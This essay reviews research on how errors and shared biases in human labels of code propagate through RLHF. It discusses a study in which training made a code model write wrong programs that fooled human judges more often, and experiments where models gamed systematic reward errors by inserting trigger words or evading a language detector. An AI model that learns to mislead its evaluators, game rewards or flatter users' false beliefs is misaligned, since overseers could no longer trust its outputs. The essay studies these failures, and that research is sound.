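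In one of these benchmarks, all five models objected to at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that people had approved. A person checked 27 of the disputed sentences and found that 24 were unsupported. If annotators judge code the same way, they will approve a long program with one fatal line because it seems mostly right. But the study didn't include code, and a crash may be harder to forgive than a wrong sentence.

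### Seeing other people's verdicts

A meaningless number shown next to code can influence how people rate it. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Wyrich and colleagues displayed a made-up comprehensibility score next to code. The score shifted participants' ratings by 1.29 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, the average rating in one group would lie beyond about 90% of the ratings in the other.

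Seeing other people's votes could have an even stronger effect, because it is often sensible to follow them. Suppose nine annotators, each right 70% of the time, judge a program in turn and can see the tally. Each uses their own judgement unless one verdict is two votes ahead, in which case they follow it. If the first two are wrong, the other seven follow, so the vote is unanimously wrong for 9% of programs. If the nine voted independently, they would all be wrong for only about 2 programs in 100,000. The majority is right 84% of the time when annotators see the tally, compared with 90% when they vote independently, and adding more annotators who can see the tally barely helps.

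Real annotators won't follow such a simple rule, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. But a labelling project can avoid the problem by hiding all votes and comments from each annotator until they have given a verdict. Stack Overflow's voters can see earlier votes and comments before they vote, and reviewers who start from someone else's review also see another person's opinion first.

*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes tools designed to counter two other biases in code review. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, and decision fatigue makes judgements worse after many decisions. Reviewers accepted the tools well, though user tests of this kind do not measure how many more bugs people find. Fatigue becomes a shared bias if every annotator sees the files in the same order,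 since they will all be tired when they reach the last one. Shuffling the order for each annotator spreads the mistakes across different files, where the other annotators can outvote them.

### When a cue is a bias

Whether a cue is a bias depends on what the annotator is supposed to judge. Suppose someone adds the comment "return the shared values in order" above the last line of `common`. The function behaves as before, so if more people now call it correct, the comment has biased them. If they are rating readability instead, the comment should lower the rating, because it is false. A comment warning that sets don't keep their order could fairly raise the readability rating, and it would also help people see that the function is wrong.

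Relying on a cue can be reasonable at first and become a bias later. Suppose 80% of well-commented programs work but only 60% of the others do, because careful programmers also write more comments. An annotator who can't follow a program is then right to trust it a little more if it has good comments. But once a model comments all its code, whether or not the code works, comments no longer help predict correctness. Annotators who still rely on them are biased, and training on their votes can make the model add comments habitually.

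Extra length can likewise improve code or clutter it, depending on the code's purpose. In one example from Mittal and colleagues, a developer chose an edit with more comments and less protection against errors, while an AI judge chose one with fewer comments and more protection. Judging which of them was biased requires knowing what the code was for.

### Experts who want different things

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree when both programs work. The team, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, recruited 73 experts who had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering and had passed a qualifying test. Three experts rated each of 2,944 pairs of Python programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

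In one pair, both programs generated Fibonacci numbers, but B had far more comments. Three experts rated the pair 5, 1 and 1, with the 5 favoring B, so any two experts differed by 2.67 points on average. A majority vote would record a preference for fewer comments and omit one expert's strong preference for more.

| Quality | How the two programs differed | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|
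| Commenting | Few or many comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | One block of code or several functions | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How fast the need for time and memory grows with the input | 1.67 |
| Readability | A low or high score on a readability formula | 1.49 |
| All pairs | | 1.74 |

If two people picked whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average gap would be 1.94, almost exactly the figure for commenting. The comparison is rough because random ratings would be closer together if people mostly used the middle of the scale and further apart if they mostly used the ends. Still, three experts are too few to establish how many comments experts in general want.

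Some of the disagreement may be carelessness. No expert rated the same pair twice, so the study can't show whether they would have given the same rating a week later.

Experts may also have judged something other than the quality in question. In one pair, the task was to choose the most valuable items under a weight limit. One program tried every combination, and the other used a much faster method. The experts' ratings were 3, 2 and 1, so two of the three leaned towards the slow program. GPT-5 also preferred the slow program, explaining that only it returned the list of chosen items, which the task required. If the two experts noticed this too, they did not misjudge the programs' speed.

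In a separate survey, 25 software engineers confirmed that these choices depend on project and company requirements, which an outsider often doesn't know. Mittal and colleagues asked other annotators to judge 30 examples of each kind of coding task and compared their majority vote with the original user's choice. The two matched in 83% of cases when the code completed what the user was typing, 70% in chats and 67% for edits to existing code. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and with only 30 examples, the 95% confidence interval for edits runs from about 49% to 81%. If the true figure is near 67%, the majority vote would be wrong for the user in about a third of edits, even if the annotators had good reasons.

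### How a reward model merges different wishes

A reward model has to turn these different wishes into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the consequences in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the annotator is or what they were looking for.

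The standard method gives every output a score u and assumes that people prefer output a to output b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Preference learning finds the scores that best fit people's recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, these scores rank the outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that rates each output by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

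Suppose 60% of annotators care only about readability and 40% only about speed, and they compare three programs:

| Program | Readability | Speed | Average share who prefer it to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Best | Slowest | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% |
| Quick | Second | Fastest | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% |
| Cryptic | Worst | Second | (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20% |

The reward model ranks Quick first, although 60% of annotators prefer Clear to it. Quick benefits because everyone prefers it to Cryptic. Without Cryptic in the data, Clear would come first. The ranking of two programs can therefore depend on which other programs the model in training happened to write. Quick may well be a good compromise, but nobody on the project chose this way of compromising.

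Annotators can also exploit the rule. If those who care about readability pretended to prefer Cryptic to Quick, Quick's average would fall to 40% and Clear would win. The labels would then be inaccurate even as a record of what the annotators think.

A choice between two programs also doesn't show how much the difference matters. Suppose a safety check makes a program one point less convenient for 80% of users but prevents a ten-point loss for the other 20%. Its average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet users vote 80 to 20 against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Standard training ranks outputs by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. Ordinary mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but it fails if people disagree much more about some programs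 than about others.

Their own method learns a range of scores for each output rather than one, which helps detect when annotators used different criteria. They tested it on chat data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on both together. A low figure is a sign that the data is missing something, but it doesn't show whether annotators had different aims or just found some outputs hard to judge, because the method counts both as hidden context.

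The Borda result applies to reward models that learn from comparisons. cRLHF has no such model, but it also combines judgments from annotators who may apply different standards, and it treats all their differences as differences in reliability.

### Discounting disputed labels

Some methods, including RGPO, give less weight to items on which annotators disagree. The effect depends on why they disagree.

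Suppose five annotators judge 100 programs, and 10 of these have a security flaw that only two of the annotators know about. The vote on those 10 is three to two in favour, and everyone is right about the other 90. Halving the weight of disputed items helps here, because it lowers the share of training weight on wrong labels from 10% to 5.3%. But those 10 labels are still wrong, and reliability scores based on agreement would again rank the two annotators who found the flaw below the three who missed it.

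Suppose five annotators compare 100 pairs of working programs. Three prefer readable code and two prefer fast code. In 60 pairs, one program is both more readable and faster, so everyone votes for it. In the other 40, the more readable program wins three to two. None of these labels is a mistake. Halving the weight of the disputed pairs reduces their share of the training weight from 40% to 25%, so the model learns less from the cases where it has to trade speed for readability, and those cases still teach it only the majority's preference. If the project estimates reliability from agreement with the majority, the two who prefer speed score 60%, and their preference looks like a 40% error rate.

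Both situations produce three-to-two splits, so the votes alone cannot distinguish them, but the dissenters' reasons often can. Someone who thinks a program is faulty can supply an input on which it fails, and the project can test the program on that input. If the dissenters instead say they want faster code, no test can show they are wrong, and the project has to decide whether its users need speed more than readability.

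## How do labelling errors pass into a trained model?

Suppose annotators compare two programs for the same task. One is correct but plain, and the other is tidy and well commented but has a fault like the one in `common`. If 60% of annotators prefer the tidy program, a model trained on their labels could write such programs almost always or only rarely, rather than about 60% of the time, because the outcome also depends on what the model wrote before and how strongly training favours high reward.

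### From labels to rewards, and from rewards to behaviour

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the formula in the last section that turns scores into preference probabilities. It is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If people prefer output a to output b with probability p, the rewards r of the two outputs differ by

r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p))

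The reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% preference gives a gap of 2.2.

Training then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. To keep it close to the starting model, developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

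new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If one program's reward is higher than another's by Δ, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(Δ/β). A small β means a weak penalty, so even small differences in reward change the odds greatly.

### Random flips and a shared bias in numbers

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer the correct program, but random errors flip 20% of all labels. The correct program then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. Its lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05 but stays positive, so training still favours the correct program.

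Now suppose there are no random flips, but 60% of annotators prefer the tidy, faulty program. Its lead is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that wrote the faulty program 10% of the time before training would write it 86.5% of the time afterwards.

The table also shows what happens if nine annotators judge the pair independently and the project trains on their majority vote.

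| Labels | Share favouring the correct program | Its lead in reward | Faulty program's share after training (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90% | +2.20 | Under 0.001% |
| Random flips | 74% | +1.05 | Under 0.001% |
| Random flips, majority of nine | 94% | +2.80 | Under 0.001% |
| Shared bias | 40% | −0.41 | 86.5% |
| Shared bias, majority of nine | 27% | −1.01 | 99.96% |

Merging labels from several annotators corrects random errors but amplifies any bias the annotators share. A mild preference for the faulty program becomes a strong one in the merged labels before the reward model is trained on them.

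These figures come from a simplified case in which the model chooses between only two programs, the project has unlimited comparisons, the reward model fits them perfectly, and training reaches the exact optimum. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum. The figures also depend heavily on β. With β = 1, the same shared bias would raise the faulty program's share only from 10% to 14%.

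Randomly flipped labels also weaken a shared bias. If 20% of the biased labels flip, the 60% preference for the faulty program falls to 56%, and that program's share after training is 55% instead of 86.5%. But a developer who notices that training has become less effective may lower β to compensate, which strengthens the bias again.

### Could working conditions create a shared bias?

Annotators may share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that sustained stress could change what annotators reward, and that the change could be similar for many people at the same company.

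In a simple model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises their probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53%, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by 3.3, so its share could rise from 10% to 27%.

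Correlation between the annotators' labels makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its size. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained annotators will favour emotionally validating replies to people in distress. They propose a way to test this but have not measured an effect on preference labels, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who repeatedly see violent or abusive material. The prediction has little to do with code, but the same arithmetic applies to any condition that pushes many annotators in the same direction. For instance, annotators with a tight quota might all read less of each program and rely more on its comments.

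A project could check whether labels drift during a working session, or change for many annotators at once after new rules or a heavier workload. It would have to account for changes in the programs being labelled over the same period. If the labels are stable after that adjustment, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

### When does training amplify a bias?

The most detailed theory of how training amplifies annotators' biases concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures sycophancy by how often a model's answers agree with a false belief conveyed in the prompt.

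Their first theorem covers any trait that an output can have, such as agreeing with the user or having many comments. It compares the trait with exp(reward/β) across the starting model's outputs. Training makes the trait more common exactly when the two have a positive covariance, meaning that they tend to be high together. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the change in its share is

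q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / (q m₁ + (1 − q) m₀)

Here q is the share of outputs with the trait before training. The average of exp(reward/β) is m₁ for outputs with the trait and m₀ for outputs without it. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β here. In the tidy program example, q is 0.1, m₁ is 58 and m₀ is 1, so the formula gives a rise of 0.765, as before.

The increase also depends on how often the model wrote the faulty program before training. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise that share to about 5%. If it never did, the formula gives no increase.

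Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an output with the trait and one without it can create a reward gap between the two groups. Across these pairs, they average the log-odds that annotators prefer the output with the trait. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, outputs with the trait receive a higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds is positive. When the fit is imperfect, the theorem guarantees a higher reward only if the average log-odds exceeds a margin that grows with the size of the fitting errors.

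Under weak training, a trait becomes more common if outputs with it earn a higher average reward than outputs without it, and less common if they earn a lower one. Under strong training, the outputs with the highest rewards count for much more, which can reverse the effect.

### Why a bias on most pairs is not enough

Annotators can prefer outputs with a trait in most comparisons and still give them a lower average reward, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%.

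Suppose 85% of tidy but faulty programs hide their faults well, and annotators prefer these to a plain, correct program 60% of the time. The other 15% crash immediately, and annotators prefer them only 1% of the time. Overall, the faulty programs win 51% of comparisons. But their log-odds of winning are +0.41 when the fault is well hidden and −4.6 when the program crashes, so the average across all the faulty programs is −0.34.

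Very weak training (β = 5) would slightly reduce the share of faulty programs that fool people, from 10% to 9.8%. But strong training (β = 0.1) would raise it to 84%, because it eliminates the programs that crash and keeps the ones that fool people. An average taken before training can therefore be a misleading guide to the effects of strong training, making them look less harmful than they are.

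### Which parts of the theory apply to code?

The theorems about training and the condition on annotators' log-odds apply to any definable trait, including surface cues in code. Agreement with the user matters to the explanation of where the bias comes from and to the proposed correction.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This could matter on public voting sites such as BigCodeArena, where users judge programs they requested. A user who wrongly thinks that a set keeps its elements in order may prefer a program that relies on that order.

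The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. If these answers would otherwise become more common, the smallest penalty that prevents it is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

In the example of the tidy program, this gives 0.41, which equals the faulty program's lead, so the faulty program's share stays at 10%. The penalty prevents an increase but does not remove the faults that the starting model already had.

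The correction is harder to apply to code. If a user's belief is false, every answer that endorses it is wrong, so the penalty applies only to bad answers. But many tidy programs are correct, and a penalty on comments would discourage good documentation. To penalise only programs that are both tidy and faulty, the project would need to know which programs are faulty, and it could then reward correctness directly.

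Another approach changes how the reward model learns from doubtful labels. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's judgement is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where unreliable feedback was likely, reward models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy. For code, this would help if a project knew which kinds of fault its annotators tend to miss. Treating the affected labels as noisier would weaken the bias but not reverse it.

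Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

They then had a model write N answers to each question and selected the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This supports the direction of change the theory predicted. They did not run the experiment on code or test their own correction, though an earlier study had found that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy.

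### What happens when training pushes too far?

A reward model also makes mistakes when every label is right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the one with the higher gold reward as better, so no label was wrong. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller models.

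The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is reward over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold reward well:

- Best-of-N sampling: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a / (2b). Gao and colleagues worked out this curve from data with N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

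Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the best gold reward a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also explain why simple random error cannot account for the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error. Choosing outputs with higher scores then always raises the expected true reward, although by less than the score rises. If the error varies as much as the true reward, the expected true reward rises half as much as the score. For the true reward to fall, the errors must take another form, such as being larger for the kinds of output that training makes more common.

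Stopping when the gold reward peaks would not correct shared annotator bias, because the gold reward in these experiments represents the judge's own preferences. If the judges are people who like tidy but faulty programs, the gold reward would keep rising as the model wrote more of them. Monitoring approval by fresh annotators can detect the reward model's errors, but it will miss errors that the annotators share.

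More labels raise the achievable reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is larger than about log M, the additional training risks over-optimisation. In the pure form of this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

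Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on prompts that included code. They repeated the test with noisy labels, of which 33.6% differed from the judge's true preference. The gain still followed the law, with a slightly looser fit. But the noise was independent from one label to the next, so the experiment did not test the effect of shared bias. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

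Reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise in their labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted, and the model still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer. With completely random labels, the model scored 0.532, close to chance. A systematic shift in the ratings made little difference, but this kind of shift reflects how annotators use the scale rather than a preference for one kind of answer.

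The amount of noise in real datasets is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are noisy. Some of these labels may reflect real differences of opinion rather than mistakes. The paper also notes that annotators disagree more on difficult or ambiguous prompts, so some labels are more likely to be wrong than others.

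### Which steps drop out in cRLHF?

Wong and Tan's method has no reward model, so it does not fit a Bradley-Terry model or convert preferences into log-odds. Shapira and colleagues' results about how comparisons shape a reward therefore do not apply to it. There is also no reward model to give undeserved high scores to programs that no annotator has seen.

The optimum under a KL penalty and the covariance theorem both hold for any reward, including one with labelling errors. If the crowd wrongly accepts the last line of `common`, the function's reward rises from 0.75 to 1. At β = 0.1, this error alone would multiply the function's odds relative to any other program by about 12. The effect in Wong and Tan's experiment was probably far smaller, since each model trained on so few programs.

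cRLHF counts every line above its 0.5 threshold as fully correct, so a slight bias shared by annotators can affect the reward as much as a strong one. The majority vote in the table has a similar effect.

### Can a model learn from wrong rewards?

If the reward is simply "correct" or "incorrect", a model can learn from surprisingly noisy labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on

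J = share of correct programs approved − share of faulty programs approved

Training makes correct programs more common if J is positive and faulty ones more common if it is negative. As long as J stays positive, labelling errors slow learning without changing the final result. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards and confirmed that the direction of learning reverses when J changes sign.

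J can change during training, though. In the earlier hidden-bug example, 50% of programs are correct, 30% have visible bugs and 20% have hidden bugs. A single annotator approves 85% of the correct programs, 15% of those with visible bugs and 90% of those with hidden bugs. Annotators therefore approve 45% of all faulty programs, so J starts at 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. Once training has eliminated the visible bugs, only hidden ones remain, and J drops to 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05.

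The next table uses the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with the probability of approval as the reward.

| | Correct | Visible bug | Hidden bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Moderate training (β = 0.1) | 60% | Under 0.1% | 40% |
| Strong training (β = 0.01) | 2% | Under 0.1% | 98% |

Moderate training improves the model overall but doubles the share of programs with hidden bugs, and strong training ruins the model. If the reward were instead a majority vote of nine annotators, moderate training would produce 70% correct programs and 30% with hidden bugs. The majority approves both kinds of program almost every time, so they earn nearly the same reward.

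Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a model can tolerate when learning to write code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed, and deliberately reversed some of the test results. Without errors, its average score on 90 other problems rose from 0.49 to 0.89. With error rates up to 20%, its final score was within one percentage point of that result, and at 30% it was about two points lower. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The confidence intervals include larger losses than these averages.

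In these runs, an error reversed the results for every program in a group of attempts at the same problem. If this happens with probability e, the average training signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks but keeps the correct direction as long as e is below one half. At a rate of 10%, errors that affected individual programs or tests did somewhat more harm, but Plesner and colleagues ran those comparisons only once or twice per model.

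If labelling errors are redrawn each time the model returns to a problem, a program that got an undeserved reward once will usually not get it again. Annotators who share a blind spot, however, reward the same kind of fault every time. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 synthesis of research on reward errors, calls an error random if it does not depend on the question or the answer beyond whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. It notes that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

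Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With accurate rewards, the two models they trained went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic approval of wrong answers had much worse effects:

- **Plateau.** When any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned a reward, the models learned to begin with that word. Their reasoning was mostly correct, but they stopped improving because they earned the reward either way.
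- **Collapse.** When the word was "python", the models began to write code-like text with made-up results instead of doing the sum. Their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The effect of rewarding a phrase depended on how often the models' answers containing it were right before training. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause a plateau if those answers were right more often than average, and a collapse if they were wrong more often than average. By analogy, annotators' shared taste for comments would do less harm if the model's well-commented programs were usually correct.

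The false approval rate before training did not predict the outcome. In one test, Egashira and colleagues also rewarded wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and learning reached a plateau. When they accepted near misses on only one side, they approved fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse. A project that measures its annotators' false approval rate before training therefore also needs to know which faults the annotators approve, and to measure the rate again on the programs the model writes later.

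Systematic rejection of correct answers did much less damage. Even when every answer in English counted as wrong, the models still learned to do the sums after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. If the same holds for code, a model will mostly change its style when annotators all reject an unfamiliar but correct one, but it can stop improving when they all approve the same fault.

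Using a correct check to assign rewards on one training step in ten was mostly enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing the collapse required a correct check on every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit that had earned the undeserved reward and learned to combine it with correct answers.

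## Has training on human approval produced code that only looks right?

In theory, a model trained on approval will write more programs with faults that its judges overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a benchmark of hard programming problems. They then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems and compared the programs it wrote before and after PPO.

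No large enough set of human labels existed for these problems, so the researchers replaced them with a reward modelled on how people checked programs in a pilot study. The participants mostly ran a program on a few simple inputs, with an average of 2.4 tests each. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those the model's programs had passed most often before the second stage. APPS has 34 tests per problem on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

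Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned $9 for a fully confident verdict if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

After training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed.

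| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students got 45.7% of their verdicts wrong, which is only slightly better than guessing at random. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different problems. It does not come from the students making less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

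An increase this large would also undo much of the benefit of voting. If nine people judged independently and every wrong program were equally convincing, a majority would approve 9% of wrong programs before training and 45% after.

The evidence is weaker than these large differences suggest. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but the test across students only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049), and the comparison involved only one trained model.

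### What the students agreed about

The experiment also gives a rare measurement of how much of people's agreement about code comes from judging its correctness accurately. Two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but a person's verdict correlated with correctness at only 0.49.

If people's errors were independent once the true answer is fixed, two verdicts would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The observed figure is much higher, so people must have been responding to something else they had in common. If each verdict has a correlation r with the truth and any two verdicts have a correlation ρ with each other, the average of k verdicts has this correlation with the truth:

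r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Number of people | With the measured agreement (ρ = 0.63) | If errors were independent (ρ = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few people, as it did in the hidden-bug example.

People's verdicts probably agree partly because people tend to try easy inputs. The two-test reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, so it predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's did. But part of the agreement could reflect real quality that the strict definition of correctness ignores. A program that passes 33 of 34 tests counts as wrong, the same as one that passes none, so two people who both think well of it are not simply making the same mistake. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

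### How the programs became harder to judge

Wen and colleagues compared the programs with the students' written reasons and found three changes. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, usually three to five, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students found the logic harder to follow and relied more on tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

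In one case, a program passed all four of a student's tests and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. In another, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet the student recognized that the earlier model's program was wrong and approved the trained model's. The earlier model's program had its main check in a separate function, where the error was easy to see.

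Training rewarded the model for handling easy inputs, and people check easy inputs, so the model did not need any notion of a human judge to produce code that only looks right. The loss of readability is harder to explain, because the reward did not depend on readability.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues used a reward that required a program to pass all the tests, and correctness improved. On the 160 problems that people judged, approval and false approval rose much less than they had with the two-test reward, and the students' confidence became better calibrated. This suggests that the two-test reward caused most of the trouble, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

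### Was the experiment realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended consequence of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in December 2025, after inspecting the code and repeating part of the work. Their analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later appeared on the ICLR 2026 blog track.

Chandna and colleagues found that the training code in the programming experiment cut problem descriptions off after 384 tokens, which shortened about a third of them. A model can't reliably solve a task when the end of its description is missing, but it may still learn to handle easy inputs. The training code also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have favoured dense programs, which would explain why the model's programs became harder to read.

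They found worse problems in a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one version of this second experiment by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had brought no improvement in the original. When they kept the newer model but removed the story again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains only part of the original result,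 and they did not test which of their other changes explain the rest.

The repaired experiment shows that the model became more accurate, but it had no human judges, so the model could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training or the human study for programming, citing a tight computing budget. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect on code. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say commercial products trained on user feedback have already done so.

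The original team replied that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have the same problem. The team withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the effect as unintended, though they grant that intention is a matter of degree. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper mentions neither choice.

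The comparison with the all-tests reward weakens the criticism for code. If that run had the same length limits, which seems likely, the limits alone cannot explain why people were fooled so much more often under the two-test reward, though they may have made the effect larger. A more basic limitation is the reward's crude imitation of human judgement. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward covers only what hurried judges check, but real annotators' labels also contain information that two easy tests miss.

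### Approval that did not harm code

An older result shows that training on human preferences need not make code worse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models that had received extra training on Python code, using crowdworkers' preferences about general conversation. HumanEval scores rose for the larger models and fell for the smaller ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, improved on pass@k at every value of k tested, from 1 to 100.

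The gains were modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the originals.

The crowdworkers' data contained hardly any code, and most of the workers probably had little programming expertise, so their preferences can't have taught the model which programs were correct. Bai and colleagues think the model got better at following instructions in general, which would also explain why a good prompt helped as much. The result counts against the idea that training on human approval always makes code worse, but it is weak evidence on whether people label code accurately. Bai and colleagues warned that, in their own chat data, errors too subtle for people to notice would no longer be penalised.

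### When users' reactions become the reward

Paid annotators usually don't depend on the code they judge. Users have a task to finish and may discover a fault while using the code. But they are not trying to give accurate labels, and a company has to infer what their clicks and replies mean.

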